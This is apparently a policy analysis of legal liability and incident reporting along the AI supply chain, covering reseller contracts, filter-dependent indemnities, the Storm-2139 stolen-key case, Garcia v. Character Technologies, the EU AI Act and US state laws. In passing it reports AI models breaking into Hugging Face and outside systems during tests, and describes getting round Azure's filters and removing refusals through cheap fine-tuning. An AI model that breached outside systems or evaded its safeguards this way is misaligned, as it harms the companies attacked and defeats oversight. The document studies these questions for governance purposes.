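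Customers who use Claude on Bedrock are subject to terms from both AWS and Anthropic. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, although AWS runs the model and sends the bill. It lists AWS as the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic's terms require customers to tell Anthropic promptly if someone has compromised their account, but the list of customer responsibilities in AWS's main agreement includes no matching duty to tell AWS. Read literally, these terms require a bank that loses a Bedrock key to tell Anthropic but not AWS, even though AWS can shut down the account and Anthropic has no access to it.

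| | AWS | Microsoft | Google | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for use of the account | Customer, even for unauthorised use | Customer, for any use that breaks the terms | Customer, for any use | Customer, even for unauthorised use |
| What the customer must do about misuse | Suspend offending end users; tell Anthropic if a Claude account is compromised | Report possible misuse to Microsoft | Stop unauthorised use and report it to Google | Report suspected theft of keys to OpenRouter |
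| Whose output the company will defend in a copyright case | Its own models' | Azure OpenAI's and some other products' | Its own models' | Nobody's |
| Does that depend on filters? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

### Indemnities that depend on filters

An indemnity is a promise to defend a customer against a third party's claim and pay the customer's resulting losses. The AI indemnities in these contracts cover intellectual property claims, mainly over copyright, so none would help a hospital sued for giving a patient the wrong dose.

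Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, provided they used the guardrails and filters set out in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* (2024). An app for open-ended writing must block jailbreaks and known copyrighted text. Its system prompt must tell the model not to infringe copyright, and the customer must test the app for copied material and keep the results. If the app shows users streamed text before the filter has checked it, the commitment does not cover any text that the filter later flags.

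None of these conditions concerns hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. If Microsoft had allowed it, Müller's company could therefore have switched off the self-harm filter without losing its copyright protection.

AWS defends customers who use its own models, such as Nova and Titan, with no cap on what it will pay. But customers lose this protection if they interfere with available filters or fail to enable them. Bedrock Guardrails is optional, so a customer that hasn't turned it on should ask AWS whether Guardrails counts as an "available" filter. Google's protection also lapses if a customer disables or circumvents filters, according to the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Google Cloud lists only its own models as covered, so Claude isn't covered.

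Anthropic itself defends customers who use Claude on Bedrock, and its terms don't require them to keep filters on. The terms exclude claims that arise from combining Claude with technology Anthropic did not supply, but only to the extent that the combination caused the claim. Almost every integrator combines Claude with such technology. A filter that deletes text is unlikely to cause a copyright claim, but a search tool that feeds newspaper articles to the model easily could.

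Buying through a gateway may give a customer less legal protection than buying directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) indemnify its own API customers for output, with exceptions. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) excludes output from its indemnity. It also makes the customer cover claims that arise because OpenRouter suspended, or failed to suspend, the customer's access to a model. If someone sued OpenRouter for ignoring obvious misuse, OpenRouter could pass the cost to the customer, which weakens its financial reason to monitor well.

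### The AI Controls Matrix

Cloud companies have long split responsibility for security with their customers. AWS, for example, secures the data centres and the systems that run its services, and customers secure what they put there. The analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case argue in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) that this division no longer fits AI agents, because authority is spread along a chain of companies. They want the companies in each chain to settle who can act, who can stop an action, who can prove what happened and who pays.

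The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides responsibility in more detail in its AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025. The matrix divides ownership of 243 controls in 18 areas among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, "orchestrated service provider", application provider and AI customer. Some controls belong to one role and others to several. An orchestrated service provider combines models and tools into a service that others build on, so a commercial gateway would fit there.

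Breach notification is an example of a control that applies along the chain. The control, which comes from the association's older matrix for cloud services, requires an organisation to have a procedure for reporting confirmed and suspected breaches, including relevant ones at its suppliers, and to meet any deadlines set by contracts and laws.

Suppose malware like that in the compromised versions of LiteLLM steals the model keys from a commercial gateway. The gateway company should tell the integrators that use it. An integrator that sells an app to hospitals should replace its keys, warn the cloud platform and tell the hospitals if the theft affects them. The platform should look for traffic from the stolen keys and report what it finds to the integrator. The model developer is told last, and may be told only if its contract with the platform requires it.

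The matrix is voluntary, and this control sets no deadline. If neither the gateway's contract nor the law sets one, the company could follow its procedure and still take weeks to warn anyone. The matrix answers some of Vellante and Case's questions, but not the question of who pays.

### Do resellers' safety frameworks cover the models they resell?

Amazon and Microsoft have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on testing models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping to make biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes both. Amazon promises safeguards when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a danger threshold. On that wording, the promise covers Amazon's own Nova models but not the Claude or OpenAI models on Bedrock.

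Microsoft's quoted wording refers only to "a model", without specifying whose. METR lists Microsoft among the companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment of a model. Microsoft can't halt the development of Grok, so the development conditions make sense only for its own models. It can refuse to deploy a model it resells, as it did for a time with Grok 4, but it did not attribute that delay to its framework.

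Both resellers therefore test other developers' models to some extent, but neither has made a clear public commitment about what result would stop a sale. If a framework covered resold models, customers would know in advance what Amazon would do after a finding like the Fable 5 bypass.

Repeating all of a developer's tests would be expensive, and a reseller may lack the specialists or model access to do it. It could still require the developer's test results before listing a model, and publish the conditions under which it would remove one.

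### Storm-2139: stolen keys on Azure

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that used stolen customer credentials to act, in effect, as an unofficial reseller of the Azure OpenAI Service. Some members built the tools, others supplied access to paying users, and the users made images that Microsoft's rules prohibit, including sexual images of real people without their consent. The group also used software to try to get around Azure's safeguards.

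Azure's customers were responsible for keeping their credentials secret. Microsoft wrote in its complaint that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys, but it saw a pattern of systematic theft from several customers. It later said the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources. A customer that accidentally publishes a key has failed in its duty, but Microsoft was better placed to see one group using keys from several companies.

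Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. A customer might have noticed an odd bill or unfamiliar usage, but would not have known that others had the same problem. The case supports the argument for monitoring across accounts, at least when the monitor can see all of them.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. Its claims included computer fraud and did not depend on an AI-specific law. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which helped it gather evidence about the group. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The customers whose keys the group used did not have to bring the case themselves.

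*Notification.* Microsoft revoked the group's access and made the case public in January 2025, more than five months after it discovered the misuse. In February it said it was preparing to refer suspects to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Microsoft did not say in its announcements when it told the affected customers, or whether it told OpenAI, whose models the group had used. Microsoft promises prompt notice when a security breach exposes customers' data in its care. That promise may not apply when a thief only uses a stolen key to generate new images, because this doesn't require reading the customer's data.

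Some delay before going public was reasonable, since an early announcement could have let the group destroy evidence. That risk doesn't justify delaying a private warning to a customer, who needs to replace its keys and check what else the thief reached.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The terms above bind the companies that accept them, but not an outsider who is harmed. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. In October 2024, she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida.

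Google had not sold the app to Garcia's son, but she alleged that it had made a defective component, because the model behind the app came from work done at Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and licensed the company's technology. Google replied that the companies were separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

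In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that Character.AI could be a product for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The maker of a component can be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product, and Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test for Google. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong.

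Her ruling decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case, and other courts don't have to follow it. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what Google had done.

The ruling would be hard to apply to an ordinary reseller, because a cloud company that offers the same model to thousands of customers takes little part in designing any one of their products. The risk is greater when a supplier's engineers help a customer choose prompts, fine-tune the model or set filter thresholds. Help that makes an app safer may also be evidence that the supplier took part in its design. But refusing to help would be a poor way to avoid liability if the supplier already knew the app was dangerous.

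Suing the supplier also matters when the integrator cannot pay. The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Kahn's newsletter *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026). Anyone who sues the company later may have to wait alongside its other creditors, while Google could pay a large award in full.

### The new European rules on defective products

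The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies, through member states' national laws, to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that a company was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

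The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the product's manufacturer allowed the component to be integrated and the component made the whole product defective. A model or filter built into an app could be such a component.

Suppose an integrator sells a health app to consumers in Germany. The app uses a developer's model and a cloud company's filter, and a wrong answer about a medicine injures a user. The integrator is the app's manufacturer. If a flaw in the model made the app defective, the developer may be liable too, and the user can claim the full amount from either company. If the integrator used the system prompt to make the model leave out warnings, the developer can argue that the fault lay in the app's design.

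The cloud company's liability depends on what it supplied. If its filter helped make the app defective, it could be liable as a component maker. If it merely distributed someone else's product, it normally becomes liable only when no responsible company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A reseller of an American developer's model therefore has good reason to know who represents that developer in Europe.

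#### When a change makes an intermediary the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. Product-safety law may define what counts as substantial. Where it does not, a substantial change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

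An integrator that fine-tunes a general model to recommend drug doses could meet that test. A reseller that adds a filter for violent language probably would not, because the filter doesn't usually change the product's purpose or make it more dangerous. Removing a filter is harder to classify. If Microsoft approves a clinic's request to turn one off, the change arguably remains within Microsoft's control. An integrator that finds an unauthorised way round the filter and sells the result has a much weaker case that Microsoft should share the blame.

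A company that modified a product can escape liability if the defect lay in a part it did not change, but it would need records to show this. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and can presume a defect if it refuses. Under zero data retention, however, there may be no record of the harmful answer. An integrator that wants to prove its filter worked should keep at least the filter's results and the model version.

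The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Only individuals can claim compensation. A bank could not use it to recover the cost of a stolen key, nor could a psychiatrist recover working time lost to false positives.

### Should intermediaries face strict liability?

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it was neither careless nor malicious. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is liable for any injury the animal causes, whatever precautions the owner took. The European directive is narrower because a claimant still has to prove a defect. A rule like the one for tiger owners could make an AI company pay for harm even when its product has no defect.

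The best reason to include intermediaries in joint strict liability is that an injured person can rarely tell which layer failed. The developer knows how it trained the model, the reseller knows what its filter flagged, and the integrator knows the system prompt. If each company were liable only for proven negligence, it could blame another whose records the claimant has never seen. Under joint strict liability, the claimant could recover damages first, and the companies could then use the evidence they hold to dispute how to divide the cost.

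Intermediaries also make some safety decisions that only they can make. Microsoft, for example, chose to sell Grok despite what its own tests had found. If it had to pay for part of any resulting harm, it would have a financial reason to demand a safer model or charge more for a risky one.

The objection is strongest for a company with little control, such as AWS, which can neither see a user's intentions nor retrain Claude. Making AWS pay for every harmful answer might raise prices or drive it out of the market without making answers safer. AWS might also block too many harmless requests, because it would pay for the harm it let through but not for the time its customers lost.

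The earlier example of two filters shows how that could happen. Adding a second filter whose errors were independent of the first's caught 16 more harmful requests and blocked about 19,600 more harmless ones. Suppose each harmful request that gets through does $10,000 of damage to society, which the reseller must pay under strict liability. Each wrongful block costs the reseller $1 in lost business and its customers $20 in lost time. The second filter saves the reseller $160,000 in claims and loses it about $19,600 in business, so the reseller adds it. Customers lose about $392,000, which leaves society about $250,000 worse off. A different estimate of the harm could reverse the result.

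Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for every integrator's mistakes might prefer to sell its own health app, where it controls the prompts and filters. Integrators would then have to compete with their former supplier. Strict liability would be harder still on publishers of open-weight models, because they cannot monitor or withdraw their customers' copies.

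These objections are weaker against the company that puts its name on the finished product. It chooses the model and the users, and it can decide not to launch. Strict liability for defects makes sense for that company, with a claim against a component maker whose part caused the defect. A pure reseller should have to pay when it ignored a known danger or its own filter failed, but not simply because the request passed through its servers.

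Even that division leaves small integrators exposed. Suppose an integrator pays OpenRouter $250 a month under its standard terms and owes a patient $2 million because of a gateway fault. The European directive bars companies from limiting by contract what the patient can recover, but OpenRouter's terms cap the integrator's claim against OpenRouter at a year's fees, or $3,000.

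## The EU AI Act

The EU's Product Liability Directive determines who pays after a defective product has injured someone. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly sets duties that apply before any injury, such as testing and documenting a model. It also requires some companies to report serious incidents. The Act assigns each duty to a legal role. These roles fit developers and integrators fairly well, but a cloud company that resells a model may hold none of them, even if it runs its own filter around the model.

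### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, a recruitment tool built on the model Claude is a system.

The Act's rules on AI models cover "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its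 risks, protect it from intruders and report serious incidents.

The rules for AI systems depend mainly on what a system is for. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices. The maker of an ordinary chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Almost no duties apply to most other systems.

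The Commission's AI Office enforces the model rules, while national authorities enforce most of the system rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them risks enforcement action.

### The roles

| Role | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name | Anthropic, for Claude |
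| Downstream provider | The provider of a system with a model built into it | A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on Claude |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system professionally | An employer that uses the tool |
| Importer | A company in the EU that brings to market a system bearing a non-EU company's name | A German dealer that introduces an American tool |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU | A second dealer that sells the same tool |

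One organisation can hold several roles. If a German hospital built its own version of Scout, Duke's record-search tool, it would be both the provider, because it put the system into service under its own name, and the deployer, because its doctors used it.

The definitions of importer and distributor, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, mention only AI systems, so the Act has no named role for a company that merely passes on someone else's model.

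According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Article 25 does not cover changes to models, so the Commission addressed those in its guidelines.

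### Four companies

| Company | Provider of the model? | Provider of a system? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform that lists a model unchanged | No | No, unless it adds an app of its own |
| The same platform with its own filter | No | Probably not |
| Integrator that sells a product under its own name | No, with one exception | Yes |
| Firm that fine-tunes a model | Normally only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute | Only if it also sells or uses a system built on the model |

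#### A cloud platform that lists a model

Anthropic, not Amazon, is the provider of Claude on Bedrock, because the provider is whoever developed the model and markets it under its own name. The Commission's guidelines list cloud services among the ways a model can first reach the market. In their closest example to this arrangement, a developer uploads its model to an online repository that another company hosts, and the developer remains the provider. A cloud platform does more than a repository, since it runs the model and charges for it. If Amazon sold a chat app built on Claude under its own brand, Amazon would be the provider of that app.

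#### The same platform with a filter

The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the model's new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A filter involves no further training and leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the platform can switch it off at any time. These facts weigh against treating the platform as a new provider, even though a strong filter arguably changes the risk. Giving filter operators all the duties of a developer would also discourage filtering.

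It is harder to say whether a model and a filter together make a system. The Commission gives a user interface as an example of a component a model needs to become a system, and a filter might be another. If so, Microsoft would be the provider of the filtered service it sells as Azure OpenAI. I think this reading stretches the definition, because customers still have to build something around the service before anyone can use it for a particular purpose.

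A filter matters more when it is part of a high-risk system, because changing it may count as a substantial modification. Under the Act, this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules) and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If an integrator's assessment relied on a filter and an employer switches it off, the employer may become the provider. Adding an aggressive filter could have the same effect if it made the system less accurate. The Commission planned guidelines on substantial modification for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

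#### An integrator with its own product

An integrator that builds a recruitment tool on Claude and sells it under its own name is the provider of a high-risk system. It also becomes one if it resells a general chatbot already on the market for ranking job applicants. If it only puts its brand on a finished high-risk tool, it is still legally the provider, although the companies may divide the work differently by contract.

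Anthropic normally remains the provider of the model. But if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, including use of its model in other companies' products there, an integrator that still sells its product in the EU becomes the provider of the model as well. The integrator then has to document a model it did not train, and perhaps evaluate the model's systemic risks. An integrator could unknowingly end up in this position by using one of the "shadow" services that bypass developers' regional restrictions.

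#### A firm that fine-tunes

The Commission's indicative test for modified models is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

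6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. It would need to train on five trillion tokens to reach it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly states that such firms become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

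Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the firm doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This substitute is stricter than the normal rule for the largest models. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the normal threshold is ten times higher than the substitute, though few firms will come near either.

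Many firms fine-tune models through a cloud interface and never hold the weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may help decide who modified the model in such cases, so the firm might not count as the modifier.

A compute test can miss small modifications that considerably change a model's risk. A firm might remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests by training it on a small set of examples, which takes almost no compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that firm as a provider under its broader test of significant change, but firms will plan around the number. The Commission defends the threshold by saying that a modification of this size changes the risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. By that reasoning, the original developer is left to anticipate smaller modifications.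 It can do this for fine-tuning on its own platform, but hardly for weights that anyone can download.

A firm that passes the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models. A firm that stays below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system by selling its fine-tuned model in a recruitment tool.

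### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

The developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for integration, and some information about the training data. The documentation must also help integrators understand the model's capabilities and limits.

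An integrator is entitled to this information even if it gets the model through a reseller. A reseller is entitled to it only if it also builds a system. An integrator that believes a developer has broken the model rules can complain to the European Commission.

The minimum documentation that the Act requires from a developer does not include the error rates of its filters or notice of every change to those filters. An integrator whose product was harmed by the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 could argue that Anthropic had to update its description of the model's limits, but a contract clause requiring warnings would be more dependable.

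Some developers have made further promises in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and so agreed to answer integrators' requests for necessary additional information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. xAI did not make this promise because it signed only the chapter on safety and security.

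Integrators that sell high-risk products will eventually have a stronger right to help from their suppliers. They and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for the product must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The rule covers a cloud company's filter as well as the model, so it may be the clearest duty the Act places on such an intermediary. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added models by name to the list of supplies and introduced fines for breaking the rule.

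The fines apply to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator includes importers, distributors and deployers but not suppliers of components. A company that supplies only a filter could therefore argue that it has to make the agreement but cannot be fined for refusing.

The Omnibus also sets out the help that a system's original provider must give a company that turns it into a high-risk system, including technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use. Integrators should check for such a clause before they build, because they could take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the original provider's help.

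### Reporting serious incidents that involve a model

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. For models, the Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as the theft of a model's weights.

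The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into a number of days. Article 73 of the Act sets similar limits for providers of high-risk systems:

| What happened | Models with systemic risk, under the Code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
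| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |

Under the Code, the time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The first report can be brief, but the developer then updates it at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. All these deadlines are in the chapter that xAI signed.

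A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still report, but it has to satisfy the Commission that its own timetable is quick enough. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states on its reporting form that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers a little less reluctant to file.

### Will the next incident count?

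OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but that future incidents may fall outside the rules. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had to report even the July incident.

Hugging Face suffered a breach, but the intruders had not stolen OpenAI's weights or attacked its computers. The wording leaves unclear whether such a breach is "related to the model", since the phrase could cover only attacks *on* a model or also attacks *by* one. The Commission links its interpretation partly to the duty to protect the model, which supports the narrow reading, and partly to the duty to reduce systemic risks, which supports the broad one. The broad reading makes more sense to me, because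 it would be strange if a developer had to report someone breaking into its model but not its model breaking into another company.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, so a developer could claim that an incident in an internal test falls outside the Act. The Commission narrows this exception by treating a model as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes the code for a company's products might count as on the market, while one that has only taken tests might not, so whether the AI Office learns of a dangerous event could depend on which model was used in the test.

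Another gap is that the Act concentrates on harm that has occurred. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and someone stops it before it touches anything, developers may learn as much from the near miss as they would from a disaster. But the near miss falls outside the Act's main focus, because nobody has died and the hospital still works.

The uncertainty has already affected incident reporting. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a later case, the "RubyGems" incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. By September, Google and Anthropic had also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules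 Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found legal experts who question how far the EU's powers extend.

The AI Office can demand information from a developer without waiting for a report. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of incidents in their cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still covering the Commission's questions to both companies on 24 November. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation, so the Commission may have to rely heavily on the developer's account. The Commission can also ask only about incidents it has heard of. Hugging Face was bound to notice a break-in, but misuse on a reseller's platform may leave no public trace.

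### A stolen key that a reseller notices first

Suppose someone steals a German software company's Bedrock key and uses Claude Fable 5.2 to break into a water supplier's control system. The attack destroys equipment and causes a serious, irreversible disruption, so it falls in the two-day category.

AWS's classifiers flag some of the requests on a Monday. On Wednesday an AWS reviewer reads them and sends the software company an abuse report, without knowing whether the attack worked. The company acknowledges the report the next day and spends several days checking its logs. It then links the requests to news of the water supplier's trouble. The following Tuesday it tells Anthropic, whose terms require customers to report a compromised account.

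Anthropic must report to the AI Office by Thursday. Even if it meets this two-day deadline, the AI Office will learn of the incident ten days after AWS first saw signs of it.

| Company | What it knew first | Must it report under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Someone was using Claude to attack a network | No, because it provides neither the model nor a system |
| Software company | Someone had stolen its key | No, because the thief called the model directly and did not use the company's product |
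| Water supplier | Its control system had failed | No, because it did not provide or use the AI |
| Anthropic | Nothing, until the customer told it | Yes, as provider of the model |

The water supplier would probably have to notify a national authority under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, but it might not know that the attacker had used an AI model. AWS may also have duties under NIS2 if an incident significantly disrupts its own service, but this one did not.

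If the software company had been too embarrassed to tell Anthropic, the two-day period would never have started. The same could happen under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because the alert goes to the customer.

Signatories of the Code are supposed to make it easier for integrators, users and others to send them reports, but that doesn't oblige anyone to send one. A better rule would require a reseller to tell the developer promptly when it finds evidence of a serious incident. The main objection is that the prompts may contain a client's secrets, but a first notice could leave the prompts out. The model's name, the type of misuse and the time would be enough for the developer to start asking questions.

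### When the reseller's filter causes the harm

Incidents involving high-risk systems are handled differently. For example, a cloud platform might update its hate-speech filter, and the new version might block summaries of CVs that mention Jewish organisations. This fault is plausible because Google's older moderation service often flagged harmless texts about Jewish people. A recruitment tool built on the platform would receive no summary for these applicants and rank them last. The platform's operator would see a jump in blocked requests but wouldn't know what its customers were using the summaries for.

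Discrimination of this kind could breach fundamental rights and so count as a serious incident. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of the high-risk system, here the integrator, to report such incidents. The developer's model worked properly and the platform supplied only a component, so neither has to report under that article. The integrator needs the platform to tell it about the filter, and their agreement should require this.

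An employer that discovers the problem must first tell the integrator, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The integrator normally reports to the national market surveillance authority, which has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activemind.legal's *Article 73*. Since the Omnibus, some reports go to the AI Office instead, mainly those about systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If Google sold a recruitment tool built on Gemini, it would report to the AI Office, while an independent company selling a competing tool built on Gemini would report to a national authority. An authority that receives reports only about the independent tools might not realise that a fault lies in the model they share.

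For now, however, the integrator probably does not have to report the CV incident under the AI Act. The Omnibus kept Article 73's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading of the two provisions is that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, so Article 73 does not cover any. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) includes draft guidance and a form, published in September 2025, when the Commission still expected the reporting duty to take effect in August 2026.

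### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models, including reports under Article 55 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
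| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and education, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including Article 25 | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most of the rules on sharing responsibility along the supply chain are therefore not yet in force, although the rules on model developers are. A developer that breaks those rules can already be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An integrator selling a recruitment tool has another year before it needs a written agreement with its suppliers. If it puts the tool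 on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards, the high-risk rules may not apply to the tool at all, unless it is intended for use by public authorities.

The new ban on sexual images is the part of the Act that deals most directly with added filters. It covers systems made to produce such images. It also covers general image systems if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes. The European Union lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report, including ways around the filter.

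An integrator that sells an image app under its own name is the provider of that system, even if another company supplied the model. If Microsoft has approved the integrator to switch off Azure's sexual-content filter, that approval applies only to their contract. Since 2 December, an integrator that switches the filter off has been allowed to sell the app in the EU only if it has other safeguards that work at least as well for these images.

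## Laws in California, New York, South Korea and China

California's and New York's laws on frontier models apply only to the companies that train them, so they cover neither integrators nor resellers. The EU AI Act gives integrators a legal role but mostly doesn't cover resellers. South Korea also regulates companies that build products on someone else's model. In China, a company that offers such a product to the public has to register it, moderate its output and report illegal use to the authorities.

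### Who counts as a developer in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced most of the original text with language copied from California's law.

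The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are almost identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer is whoever trained it. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies under common control.

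California's compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier fine-tuning example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be above the EU's threshold but well below California's. It would have needed about 83 trillion training tokens to count as a frontier model in California.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
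| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it | 72 hours after a determination that it happened, or after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that it did |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Who receives the normal report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
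| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

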